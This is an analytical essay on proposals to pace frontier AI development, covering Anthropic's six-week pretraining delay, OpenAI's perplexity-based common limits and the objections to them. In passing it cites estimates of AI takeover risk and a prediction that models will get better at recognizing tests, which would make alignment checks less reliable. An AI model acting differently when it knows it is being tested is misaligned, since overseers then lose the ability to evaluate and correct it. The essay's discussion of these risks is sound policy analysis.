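Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

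Anthropic's public lead lasted only eight days, so by simple subtraction its decision to delay six weeks would put it about five weeks behind if OpenAI keeps going. The actual effect will be clear only when the next models come out. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but the proposal did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

Outsiders also can't tell how much work stopped. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one pretraining run and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. That is reasonable, but the evidence for the delay then depends on staff being willing to speak up.

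Even a real pause in pretraining may delay the most dangerous systems very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, to project the effect of the six-week delay. The median projection was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the projection slightly underestimated the postponement.

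Lifland used the same model to estimate the effect of another of Amodei's promises, and found it was larger. Amodei promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each AI model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland projected that if the company did this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These projections are uncertain, but they suggest that a company should measure a delay by how much research it postpones rather than by how many weeks one training run waits.

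### From warnings to common limits

In June, before these pauses, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society could keep up. They also set a goal of building an automated AI researcher, and said that by March 2028 AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. They argued that alignment research would need this help, but the same systems can also speed up work on capabilities.

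Pachocki was more urgent in *An Alien Mind* in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He strongly expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader measures were required.

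The US government showed little interest in slowing down. Two days after the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Curi and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the same day and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best.

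On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) offered something more specific, a measure on which companies could base a limit. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and researchers measure it on text the model has not seen in training.

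OpenAI published its own scores as logarithms of perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from about 37 percent to at least 45 percent. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent, but did not know what they would be. He also expected that, at that level, the main current methods of checking alignment would become less reliable and models would get better at recognizing tests.

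He argues for using perplexity because, in his view, new abilities mostly emerge from better prediction of text, regardless of how much of the research was done by people or AI. A benchmark covers only the abilities its designers thought to test. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply before anyone knew what the next model could do.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' chains of thought. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood. In the race model, such information makes teams less careful, but teams in the model can't make agreements. Companies that want to agree on a limit need to know how close each of them is to it.

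Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their statement of 30 November. They added that limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI also presented competition as a benefit, because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Limits that apply to every company would preserve some of that competition, but if OpenAI slowed down alone, only the other companies would still be competing at the frontier.

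### Objections to a perplexity limit

Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit, and the later statement also left open how to enforce one. Defenders treat the proposal as an invitation to work out these details. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that several of them, including OpenAI's former chief futurist Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal. That is a fair answer to critics of the details, but it means rivals have nothing definite to accept.

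Manheim's own objection was that scores aren't directly comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. Their scores are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Defenders replied that the adjustment is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, although companies would still need to use the same test text. Manheim thought that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting.

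There are also doubts about OpenAI's own curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it admitted to testing on only a small amount of unseen text. Mowshowitz argues that scores would be useful even if outsiders could use them only to compare models from the same company.

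A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these are points on Epoch's index, as they appear to be, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed the company's first reasoning models.

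In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. The estimate might be too low for them, since companies under a limit would put more effort into the kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

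Anthropic gave a version of this objection in its reply of 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. As Lorica describes the reply, developers would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training, and capabilities might then jump when the limit loosened.

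*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) presents a rival proposal that aims to slow the research itself. Companies would record everything their chips do, auditors would check the records, and a limit would apply to the share of computing used to improve capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. The limit would cover later training and the search for better algorithms, but it would require much more intrusive inspection than testing a model on a shared text.

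Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so these objections don't defeat the whole proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many ways of limiting the pace of AI. A colleague of hers thought limiting perplexity was better than limiting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. A perplexity limit would work best as one of several limits. Kaplan also wrote that a complete system would need to make up for perplexity's drawbacks.

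### Who can offer to slow down

These proposals are the best case for the Charter. A university could have suggested perplexity as a measure, but it could not have published OpenAI's scores or offered to stop training OpenAI's next model. Twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's curve, Kaplan published Anthropic's and wrote that he was "responding in kind", which is unusually clear evidence that a rival followed OpenAI.

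Anthropic followed OpenAI in disclosing data, but not in accepting a limit. OpenAI was to some extent following Anthropic, since Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he called for shared safety measures. Outside pressure may also have contributed to Anthropic's disclosure. When OpenAI published its scores, Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that this was more than Anthropic had done, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

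None of this required OpenAI to be ahead. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company sets an example and competitors have to match it. For instance, when a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a company can do this from second or joint first place. He also doubts that the best current practices are good enough to justify the AI race that comes with them.

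If a company with a short lead stops alone, its rivals pass it within weeks and the public gets the capability anyway. This is a strong objection to acting alone, but it doesn't apply to a joint delay. If two companies delay by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, however small it is. Short leads might even make agreement easier, because a freeze between equals doesn't lock in anyone's advantage. A company a year behind would have more reason to refuse.

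How long companies can delay together depends instead on their lead over everyone outside the group. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the frontier. So Bessent's objection doesn't rule out a joint American delay of six weeks, but it is much stronger against a delay of a year. A thief who copied the group's model weights could erase its lead immediately, so better security for them helps protect that lead. Anthropic's use of its six weeks was therefore more valuable than the effect on its release date suggests.

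A lead of a few months may not be nearly enough. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious before trying to negotiate that agreement. Amodei thinks that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that American companies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

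Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher formerly at Redwood Research, has estimated how much such efforts could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45 percent if the world made roughly its current effort, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to get safety measures adopted. His estimate was about 20 percent if the leading company used much of its lead to work on safety, without much help from government, and about 7 percent with a strong, enforced international agreement and a long slowdown. These are one person's tentative judgments, and he has since said that he expects a smaller reduction. The middle figure supports the Charter more than anything else here, because it implies a large benefit from one careful company. But that company would need a substantial lead, which nobody had in late 2026.

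A law could require the same delay from every American company, so none would have to trust the others to wait. Legislators could pass one without an offer from OpenAI, though its support would probably make that easier. They would still have to persuade an administration whose Treasury Secretary has ruled out a pause.

OpenAI could test the value of its offer at fairly low risk. Its published curve already includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could set that model's score as the first limit and go no higher for six weeks while it asked Anthropic and Google to do the same. If they refused, OpenAI would probably be a few weeks behind, but it would still be at the frontier.
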